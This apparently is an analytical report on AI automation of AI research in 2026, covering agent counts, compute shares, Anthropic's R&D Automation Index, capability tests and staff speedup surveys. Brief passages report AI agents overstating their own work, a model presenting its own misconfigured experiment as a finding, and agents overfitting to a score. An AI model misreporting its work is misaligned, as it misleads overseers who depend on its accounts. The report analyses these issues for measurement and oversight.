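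Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published how many agents it runs internally, their total running time, or how long they work unattended. Google's public statements about its own use of AI are mostly about the share of its code that AI generates. Meta doesn't seem to have published a number of agents either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic runs more agents than its competitors or only discloses more.

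Data on unattended work come mostly from Anthropic's Claude Code. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's figures for how long Claude Code works before it stops for a person. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic pointed out that this rise was steady across model releases, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each release, so users may also have been learning to leave the agent alone for longer. These figures cover Claude Code's users in general and predate most of the growth in agent use inside Anthropic.

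Staff at Anthropic also start agents from team chat. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that a change to Claude Code can begin on an engineer's laptop or in a Claude session in Slack. Anthropic also uses a second agent, Claude Tag, alongside Claude Code to build and ship its software, according to ZenML's *Building and Operating Claude Code with AI Agents at Scale*, a summary of a discussion with two employees. Starting a coding agent by chat message requires neither a coding tool nor much knowledge of code. This may help explain how the number of agents grew so much faster than the number of engineers.

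### How Anthropic divides its computing power

The number of agents is a poor guide to how much of a lab's computing power they use, because an agent uses AI chips only while its model is producing output. A server handles requests from many copies of the model together, so an agent waiting for a person takes up little capacity.

The experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on one safety problem allows a very rough estimate of what agents cost to run. According to The Next Web, the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 30,000 agents running without a break would cost $675,000 an hour, or about $5.9 billion a year. If they waited 80% of the time and waiting cost nothing, the total would be about $1.2 billion a year. Both figures are probably too high, because the $18,000 may include the cost of the experiments the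 nine agents ran, and an agent that sorts email needs much less compute.

Anthropic's September post also reports that safety research received 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to July 20, 2026. Safety's share was 12% in the part of that work that AI led.

Taken together, these two percentages also limit how much of the research compute went to AI-led work. Call that share *L*. AI-led safety research then used 0.12*L* of all research compute, and this can't be more than the 0.06 that safety research used altogether. So *L* is at most 0.5, or slightly more if the published percentages are rounded. AI also led a larger part of safety research than of other research:

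AI-led share of safety research = 0.12*L* / 0.06 = 2*L*

AI-led share of other research = 0.88*L* / 0.94 ≈ 0.94*L*

Measured by compute, AI led a quarter of all research, including half of the safety research and 23% of the rest. Safety projects may be easier to hand over because they are smaller and a mistake wastes less compute than one in a large training run. Anthropic's safety researchers may also be more willing to let Claude lead.

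Safety's 6% share of compute may differ from its share of Anthropic's researchers, because large training runs use a lot of compute but few people, while much safety research studies existing models. The share can also change when safety research doesn't. If the company started a training run that increased its total research compute by half, safety's share would fall from 6% to 4% even if safety research used the same amount of compute as before. Because the share can shift this way, one week is a short sample for measuring it.

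The shares also depend on how the categories are defined, since research on making a model follow instructions reliably could count as safety or as product development. According to 박정환's summary, outsiders could check the shares only if they had the category definitions and could rerun the classifier Anthropic uses to sort compute into those categories on a random sample. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside the company, with about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams have. It also expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down AI development.

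The shares give almost no information about how much compute internal agents use, because they break compute down by purpose. An agent that debugs a training script uses inference, and the training run it then starts may use a thousand times more compute, but both count as AI research. An agent that drafts a sales contract probably doesn't count as research. Anthropic could have reported that 6% went to safety whether its agents used 2% of its research compute or 30%.

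*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a fuller disclosure. Larsen and Dean write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In their example, a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers, 4% for classifiers that block misuse, 64% for capabilities research and 4% for other research, while 7% sits idle. Non-capabilities research is then about 6% of research compute, which matches Anthropic's figure, but only 4% of all compute. This breakdown still wouldn't show how many agents the company runs, because it puts internal agents and their experiments in the same category.

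Separating the two would take some work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors must check both whether the compute they can see is used as the company claims and whether there is other compute they can't see. Lifland points out that a lab could evade limits on internal agents by doing the research through its public product or another company's models, where the computing would look like ordinary service to customers. Wheatley reports that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a comparable breakdown.

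### What limits the number of agents

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for agents' output. Even nontechnical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write. The share of interactive Claude sessions spent managing other agents, for example by building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who don't manage other people spend 16% more time in meetings than a year ago. Quiroz-Gutierrez interprets this as a sign that people now do more of the coordinating and deciding while agents write the code.

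Running more agents doesn't necessarily get more work done. Suppose an employee takes two minutes to answer an agent, which then works for two minutes before it needs another answer. With two agents, the employee is always busy, answering one while the other works. With five, the employee still gives one answer every two minutes, so total output is the same. Each agent works for two minutes out of every ten and waits for the other eight, so 80% of agent time is spent waiting, as in Anthropic's study.

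Real sessions are less regular than this. Someone who leaves a session open overnight adds fourteen hours of waiting, which would raise the average even if attention were not scarce. Agents that can work longer before needing an answer would also relieve the bottleneck, and the growth in merged code suggests that this is happening.

Osmani and colleagues report that the number of changes merged per day into Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. In the company's securities filing, code per engineer rose from 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter to more than 45 times in the third. If merges grew at a steady rate between May and September, the third quarter's daily average was about six times the second quarter's. That is close to the 5.6-fold increase in the filing, which therefore probably reflects real growth in merged code and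 not a new way of counting. The employment study found a smaller rise, a fivefold increase in software engineers' commits over six months, but it may cover an earlier period.

The total of 30,000 changes a day is modest relative to the number of agents. If Anthropic was still running about 30,000 agents in September, it merged roughly one change for every 24 hours that an agent was active. Many of those agents were doing something other than coding, and some of their changes may have been large. Still, a human engineer would usually merge more than one change in 24 hours of work.

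#### Tests and version control

Anthropic's systems for handling code came under strain at about the same time. Engineers run automated tests on each change before merging it, which is called continuous integration (CI). The number of CI jobs at Anthropic rose 25-fold in six months, according to the company's *Agentic coding is straining CI*. Anthropic relied on a service that works out which tests a change could affect and runs only those. Engineers patched this service three times before finding a lasting solution.

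Testing load grew 25-fold in six months, or about 71% a month, while merged changes grew about 86% a month from May to September. The two periods may not coincide, but testing load seems to have grown roughly in line with the code. An agent can run the tests after every edit, so a single merged change may account for many test jobs. Agents waiting for slow tests still count as active, so a shortage of testing capacity could raise the number of active agents while reducing the work they get done.

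The version control system, which records every change to the code and combines the work of different people, had become Anthropic's "biggest development bottleneck", according to the company's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*. Neely (2026), in *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)*, blames queues, locks and merge conflicts, which cause only minor trouble when people write the code. Within five months, a team of seven moved the main codebase from git, the industry's standard tool, to a system built in-house (Neely, 2026).

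On average, a change arrives every 35 seconds at 2,500 changes a day and every three seconds at 30,000. If the tests for a change take ten minutes, about 17 other changes land in the meantime at the lower rate and about 200 at the higher one. Any of them may conflict with the change under test, which then has to be retested. Adding more agents leads to more conflicts and retesting until someone redesigns the system.

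#### Code review

Human review was another bottleneck, so Anthropic's Claude Code team gave most of the reading to AI. Before an engineer proposes a change, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the edits without having seen the first agent's work. Once the change is a pull request, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security. A classifier then decides, based on risk, whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers get it, and engineers can quickly switch off a faulty feature or undo the change.

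The team aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. Between June and September, the number of changes it merged more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to reverse fell by more than 40%. If the number exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, total reversals rose by about 20%. The reversal rate is better evidence of quality than staff opinions, but engineers reverse a change only if they notice the problem. Claude Code's codebase is also separate from the main one, where merges rose twelvefold, so the main codebase may have fared differently.

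Automated review can also waste computing power. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Agents in such a loop are active by any definition, but 50 rounds of review may achieve no more than three. The same post acknowledges that nobody on the team fully understands the codebase. In Anthropic's August figures, automated monitors covered all agent activity and blocked 0.002% of it, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

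#### Chips

Computing power doesn't seem to have been the main limit on interactive agents at Anthropic in mid-2026, since they spent most of their time waiting for people. That could change soon, because agents' hours have been growing much faster than computing power. They went from about equal to employees' hours in March to six times as many in August, a rate that would mean about 70-fold growth if it continued for a full year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists 4.6-fold growth in a year for the world's capacity to run agents, and total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anthropic's own spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year.

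The number of internal agents can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if the agents start from a small share of the company's compute, or if each agent comes to need less compute. After that, Anthropic would have to take chips from customers or experiments. An agent that writes experiments is little use without the compute to run them, so a lab in that position might prefer fewer agents even if its staff could supervise more.

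## How much of the research work AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which appears in the same post as its count of 30,000 agents, measures how much of each kind of AI research and development work Claude carries out. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

### How the Index works

The rating scale comes from Epoch AI. Economists often study automation by breaking jobs into tasks, and the US government maintains a large database of such tasks called O\*NET. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, June 2026) proposed a similar list for AI research. The first version divided a frontier lab's research workflow into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 based on how far it thought current AI automates the task. It compiled the list from a literature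 review and brainstorming, and asked readers to point out missing tasks.

Anthropic adopted the scale but built its own list of tasks, extracting about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

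| Level | Role of AI | Share of measured work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works fully autonomously | 0% |
| AL4 | Leads: does most of the task from high-level instructions while people supervise | 26% |
| AL3 | Collaborates | More than 64% |
| AL1 and AL2 | Assists | Less than 10%, together with AL0 |
| AL0 | None | |

The AL3 figure follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at that level or above. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) puts "leads" in quotation marks, which is sensible because the word has a narrow meaning here. Claude can lead a task even when a person chose it and planned the project it belongs to.

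The 26% also doesn't show how much faster the work goes. Suppose the percentages in the table matched how researchers divided their time before AI, and that AI makes AL4 tasks ten times faster, AL3 tasks twice as fast, and the remaining 10% no faster. By Amdahl's law, the researchers would then need 0.026 + 0.32 + 0.10, or about 45%, of their original time, an uplift of 2.2. Most of the saving would come from tasks on which Claude only collaborates, because they make up most of the work. If Claude came to lead 50% of the work and collaborated on 40%, uplift would rise to 2.9. Researchers would get about 30% more done, although the share that AI leads would have nearly doubled. None of these numbers measures acceleration, which METR assessed separately and put at roughly twice the pace of a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development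 amid slowdown calls* (2026).

### What could raise or lower the 26%

The result depends heavily on how much weight each category gets. For example, if a lab's work falls into two categories, with 90 one-hour debugging tasks all led by AI and 10 thirty-hour planning tasks all led by people, AI leads 90% of the tasks, 50% of the categories and 23% of the hours. Weighting by hours is probably best for estimating how much human work AI has taken over, but it gives a decision about a large training run the same weight as any other task of the same length.

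AI can also add to the list of tasks, because staff use Claude for some work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose AI leads one of a lab's 100 tasks, and the lab then adds 34 such tasks, all led by AI. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, although people still do all the work they did before. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise since February, but it may explain some of it.

The steep rise may also reflect the cutoff between AL3 and AL4. If people were checking Claude's work at every step in February and only at the end in August, a moderate improvement in the model could have moved many tasks across that cutoff together. The Index could next rise slowly even as Claude improves quickly at tasks it already leads. The comparison would also be less reliable if Anthropic applied the July list of tasks to February, because the list would omit work that staff had stopped doing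 by July and include work that began only because agents made it easy.

When Claude is the judge, it may favor work done by Claude. The records it relies on may include agents' own accounts of what they did, which can be too generous. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". Written records also leave out decisions made in conversation, such as when two researchers agree over lunch to drop a project. A judge that sees only the agents' logs and the finished experiment could miss those decisions and conclude that Claude led the work.

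The Index may also understate how much AI leads. It assigns one level to each category, so it may miss cases in which Claude leads a task that people usually share with it. Staff may stop mentioning Claude in messages once its use becomes routine. The figures also describe August and were probably out of date within weeks, because AI's share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months that year.

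Outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements at a workshop before Anthropic published them. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, outsiders could verify the Index only if all labs shared a method and a third party or another company's model checked the judge. A simple check would be to have Claude, a rival's model and researchers who did the work rate the same 500 tasks, then publish how often they agree. Disagreement over whether a task is AL3 or AL4 would matter most, since more than 64% of the work falls just below AL4.

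Anthropic has both a commercial and a political motive to report a high figure, since its chief executive has called for slower AI development, arguing that AI has begun to build its successors. But the company also wants rivals to use the same measurements and wants outside evaluators to check them, so a badly inflated number is riskier to publish. OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published an equivalent rating.

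### Measures that need less judgment

Chan and colleagues, who proposed metrics for AI research automation earlier in 2026, rely less on rating individual tasks. To learn how much research a company has automated, they recommend starting with the number of researchers, the distribution of compute, and the capital share of research spending, which is the portion spent on things like computing power instead of people. A finance department could calculate the capital share without relying on an AI's report of its own work.

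These measures can also change for reasons other than automation. A lab that spends $100 million on researchers and $300 million on compute has a capital share of 75%. If it buys another $600 million of compute for one large training run, the share rises to 90% with no change in who does the research. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to read several metrics together. They would be concerned, for instance, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated research output also rose.

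Chan and colleagues' closest equivalent to the Index is a record of how researchers spend their time. If Claude leads a quarter of the work, researchers should spend less time on those tasks than they used to, and time-tracking software would show where the hours went, which the Index can't. A time record wouldn't show who led a task that took a person ten minutes, so it would be useful to have both. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, which would distinguish permission to fix a script from permission to launch a training run.

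Anthropic's post covers part of this list, including compute for safety research and agent oversight. Some of the other metrics could reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report those confidentially to auditors or governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. CSET observes that public evidence on the subject currently depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases.

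### Three tests of research ability at Anthropic

Ratings of everyday work reflect both what Claude can do and what staff allow it to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three tests that measure ability more directly. Each test covers a less well-defined part of research than the one before, and Claude's advantage over people is largest on the first.

#### Making code run faster

Anthropic runs the same coding test for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

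The human figure measures how long a person takes to reach a modest speedup, so it doesn't show how much faster a person could make the code in a month. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Engineers have already tuned the code for a lab's largest training runs, so Claude would speed it up much less. Still, the test code stays the same from one model to the next, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence of rapid improvement on problems where a program can score each attempt within minutes.

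#### An open research problem

The second test is the safety project in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel. They had to find a way for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Anthropic measured success as

share of gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

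The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed and ran every experiment. They recovered 97% of the gap between the floor and ceiling scores, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week.

The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, although nine agents running without a break would finish in under four days. The cost was perhaps similar. The agents cost $18,000, while two researchers who each cost $500,000 a year would cost about $19,000 for a week, not counting any compute they used.

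People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents knew exactly what counted as success. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have partly found tricks that suited the particular models and data in the test, as often happens when someone tries many ideas against one score. A safety method that fails on large models is of limited use. The project is stronger evidence that Claude can run a research loop unaided than that it can produce research a lab would adopt.

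#### Choosing the next step

For the third test, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave several Claude models only the work up to each moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could also see the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

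Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic picked moments at which the human choice had room for improvement, and warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison of judgment. It also tried 127 moments at which the researcher had done well, and there Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Let *q* be the share of a researcher's decisions that resemble the first group, and assume that the rest resemble the second. Claude would then make the better choice in

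0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

of all cases. This reaches 50% only when *q* is about 0.68. Claude would therefore have better judgment overall only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions, which is hard to believe of people who do this for a living. The real balance is somewhat less clear, because many decisions fall between the two groups. Claude may also propose the same good step as the researcher, which can't count as a better one.

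Hindsight can also bias the judge. Checking the most likely cause of a crash first is good practice, even when the cause turns out to be something else. A judge that has the answer may mark the researcher down for doing so and reward a model that happened to guess right.

Claude's suggestions could be useful long before its judgment is better than a researcher's. A researcher who asks for a second opinion only when stuck would be consulting Claude at moments more like those in the first group, where it does best, though this depends on researchers recognizing when they are stuck.

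#### Whether judgment is the part that matters

Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. In that case AI would speed up progress considerably even if people continued to set every direction. Anthropic is responding to the objection that choosing what to study matters most, so Claude remains an assistant if it lacks good judgment. All three results are compatible with that objection.

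The reply is convincing for engineering problems but weaker when computing power is scarce. If agents can prepare a thousand experiments and the lab has the compute to run fifty, progress depends on picking the right fifty. Good judgment therefore becomes more valuable as experiments become easier to prepare. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce that judgment, but notes that models have learned other hard-to-define skills after failing at them for a while.

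### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI measures its progress against goals it set in the autumn of 2025. The first was to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI announced on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had met this goal. It defines an intern as a system that works under a person's direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

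The definition of an intern doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so a model that completes one such task in three could meet it, as could one that completes nearly all of them. The definition also describes ability rather than use, so OpenAI could reach the goal whether its staff used the system for 5% of their work or 50%. Anthropic's Index, by contrast, measures how much work people hand over but not how difficult that work is.

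OpenAI reports growing use of agents. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Agent-workdays measure running time, so this ratio doesn't show what share of the research agents did. OpenAI also reports that agents were handling more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. It expects bottlenecks to keep overall research progress from rising as fast as these measures.

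People at OpenAI still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Anthropic describes a similar division of labor in its own work. On Anthropic's scale, an intern that finishes a well-defined task under supervision would probably rate AL4 on that task. The planned researcher might not rate higher, because OpenAI describes it as working under human supervision. The main difference would be how much of the research process it covers.

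Other labs have published less specific goals. Chan and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away". Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a date or a definition that outsiders could use to check its progress.

### Two tests by Epoch AI

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested whether leading models can do research without a lab's staff. Agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye report that the agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of that technique's performance gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

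That is far below 97%, although in both tests the agents had a research problem and a clear measure of success. One reason may be that Epoch AI compared the agents with a published success. Most ideas that researchers try don't work, and a typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen far short of 15%. The results are also early and based on a single technique. But the test does require the kind of discovery that improves models, and the agents' difficulty with it fits how poorly they did when compared with good decisions by researchers at Anthropic.

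The second test gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks based on Epoch AI's own office work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output with the rubrics they would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

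None of the outputs would have been good enough to accept without revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too small a token budget for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

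This mistake shows why an AI that scores 65% on the rubric can save much less than that share of the work. A colleague has to notice that the finding is false, trace it to the budget, rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion, which could take longer than doing the experiment from scratch. Other mistakes are easy to fix. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where Epoch AI's designer had made a simple one, and a designer can see that problem at a glance.

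The average also understates how much of its work Epoch AI could automate, because the test leaves out a task that AI already does well. The researchers removed basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. AI's results have improved since February, when it failed at every task Ho tried to hand over from his own work.

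Epoch AI's results and Anthropic's Index conflict less than they appear to. Epoch AI asked whether a model could finish a task alone and found that it could not, and Anthropic found the same, with 0% of its work at AL5. A model that meets two-thirds of the requirements before a person takes over would probably count as collaborating, which is the level of most of the work at Anthropic. Anthropic's staff also have a lot of practice with agents, have tools built around those agents, and can keep for themselves the tasks that Claude does badly. Epoch AI's tasks are those of a small research organization and include graphic design, so its scores are weak evidence of how models would handle, for example, a failed training run.

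### Junior staff

If AI takes over well-defined tasks first, it should affect junior employees before anyone else. Anthropic describes a career there in three stages. New staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced people receive a goal and work out the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth solving. Claude is strongest at the first kind of work and increasingly good at the second. One employee wrote that they would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had produced results similar to Claude's in the same one or two days.

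Wilmers and colleagues' October 2026 study of Anthropic's workforce found that junior people make up a falling share of both its technical staff and its technical hires. Claude may now do work that Anthropic used to hire beginners to do, or agents may be making experience more valuable without directly replacing junior staff. Someone who supervises many agents has to divide up a project and notice when a plausible result is wrong, which is closer to a senior engineer's job than a junior one's.

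The share of junior staff can fall for several reasons that don't involve AI, and promotions alone can be enough. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical employees, of whom 300 are junior. Over a year it promotes 100 of the junior employees and hires 200 people, 60 of them junior. It now has 260 junior employees out of 1,200, so their share has fallen from 30% to 22%, even though 30% of its hires were junior and AI replaced nobody.

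Promotions can't explain a falling share of beginners among new hires, but Anthropic's growing wealth and reputation might, because it could attract experienced people who would have turned it down earlier. A company growing very fast may also prefer people who need little training, because its staff have no time to teach. And managers may hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to do the work next year, in which case the figures would reflect managers' expectations more than what Claude can do now.

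Comparing teams would help to separate these explanations. If Claude is replacing junior staff, their share of hires should fall most in the kinds of work that the Index rates AL4, and less where people still do most of the work. If Anthropic is attracting more senior people because it is richer, the share should fall more evenly across teams. Anthropic could compare them using its personnel records and Index ratings. Data from before 2025 would show whether the decline began before its staff had coding agents.

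Hiring fewer junior staff could eventually affect oversight as well. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code needed to find errors. Today's senior staff at Anthropic gained that knowledge when people still wrote the code. Their successors may have fewer chances to gain it, and fewer reasons to ask each other for help. One employee said the small favors colleagues used to do for each other created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness", and that asking Claude creates neither.

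## Staff estimates of their own speedup, checked against trials

The R&D Automation Index rates who leads a task, not how much more people get done. The simplest way to find that out is to ask them. Anthropic has asked its staff several times since August 2025, when they said AI let them get about 1.5 times as much done. By autumn 2026, staff were informally reporting about 12 times as much. METR asked technical workers at a range of organizations similar questions.

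| When | Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers | How much more they get done in the same time | 1.5 times on average |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude at Anthropic | Uplift from Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Median about 4 |
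| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | Value of their work compared with no AI | Median 1.4 to 2, depending on the question |
| February to April 2026 | The same 349 people | Speed compared with no AI | Median 3 |
| Autumn 2026 | An unknown number of Anthropic staff | Uplift from internal models | About 12 |

METR (2026) listed earlier surveys of this kind in May, and the only ones from a frontier lab were Anthropic's. OpenAI's published figures on its research staff mostly cover how long their agents run. Google measured the effect of its AI editing tool from records of developers' work, not from their own estimates.

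### The August 2025 survey

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (December 2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that a year earlier the figures had been 28% and 20%.

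The average gain of 50% is approximate because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had people choose from ranges, such as getting 40–60% more done in the same time. The highest option was anything over 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it. Anthropic had to assign that option a number to calculate an average. Counting those respondents at 300% instead of 100% would raise the average by 28 percentage points.

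More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work, the lowest option. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to cover only work that needs no checking, and others to include work that needs a quick look.

Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would otherwise not have happened. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, and experiments that were too much work to do by hand. Suppose an employee used to produce 100 units of work and now produces 150. If Claude helped with 59% of the 150, and 27% of that part is extra, then about 24 units are work that would not have been done before, which leaves 126 units of the original kind. The gain is 26% if the extra work is worthless and 50% if it is as valuable as the rest.

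For most kinds of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or understand what it had done, or because they kept working on a problem they would previously have abandoned.

Anthropic's records support the view that staff were handing over more work. In February 2025, Claude Code took an average of 9.8 actions in a row without human input, and by August it took 21.2. Anthropic also reports a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. A count of pull requests is more objective than a survey answer, but pull requests vary in size, and a tool that makes small fixes easy will increase their number.

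The sample was not random. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting the survey in Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to reply. Anthropic asked for respondents' names in the first question, and it acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product.

### From 2 times to 12 times

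Anthropic has also reported smaller internal surveys in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the heavy users who responded reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, so a few of them must have given very high figures. The February 2026 survey for Claude Opus 4.6 had 16 respondents, and METR regards their estimates as consistent with an uplift of about 2.

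In March 2026, Anthropic ran a larger poll with a more careful question. It asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI models, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much output with the model.

Anthropic first reported this result in April, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. According to Kwa, the same document put AI's effect on the company's overall progress "well short of" a doubling. Research also depends on compute, so overall progress can speed up less than individual researchers do. Even so, under Greenblatt's rough rule for combining labor and compute, an uplift of 4 for every researcher would make research about 2.1 times faster, so Anthropic may have discounted its staff's answers. Anthropic later wrote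 that the true uplift in March was probably "somewhat lower" than 4, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

The meaning of an uplift of 4 is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests it could mean that Anthropic would do equally well without its AI tools if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour they work now. Greenblatt, who wrote the piece, would expect much faster AI progress if this were true.

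The figure of 12 comes from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes it as based on informal self-reports by Anthropic staff about the company's internal models. Neither the number of respondents nor the question they answered is public.

People could easily misunderstand a question about their own speedup. Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as being like a researcher living through ten days for every day in the outside world, thinking, reading and talking ten times faster. Having ten assistants helps much less, because the work has to be divided up and coordinated, but an employee with a dozen busy agents might still answer "12".

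*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees when they assessed Anthropic that autumn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it describes individual staff, not the company as a whole. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, from about the same time, which put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

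### Why the answers may be too high

Respondents have to imagine doing their current work without AI. This gets harder every year, as people forget how long tasks used to take and new staff arrive who have never done the job without AI.

In METR's survey, the answers depended on the wording of the question. Respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked about the value of their work in three ways: how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR intended the first and third questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. The medians across all three questions ranged from 1.4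 to 2.

#### Speed and value

When METR asked the same people about speed instead of value, their median answer was 3. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because AI leads people to take on tasks that are quick with AI but not very important.

METR gives an example in which someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and works the other 36 hours as usual. Without AI, the same work would have taken 156 hours, so the person could truthfully report being 3.9 times faster. But they would never have built the website without AI, and it might make their work only slightly more valuable.

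METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about speed in this way. To limit this, the March poll asked only about projects people would have worked on anyway. That excludes an unrelated website, but respondents could still count an unnecessary dashboard built for one of those projects.

#### Who answers, and how carefully

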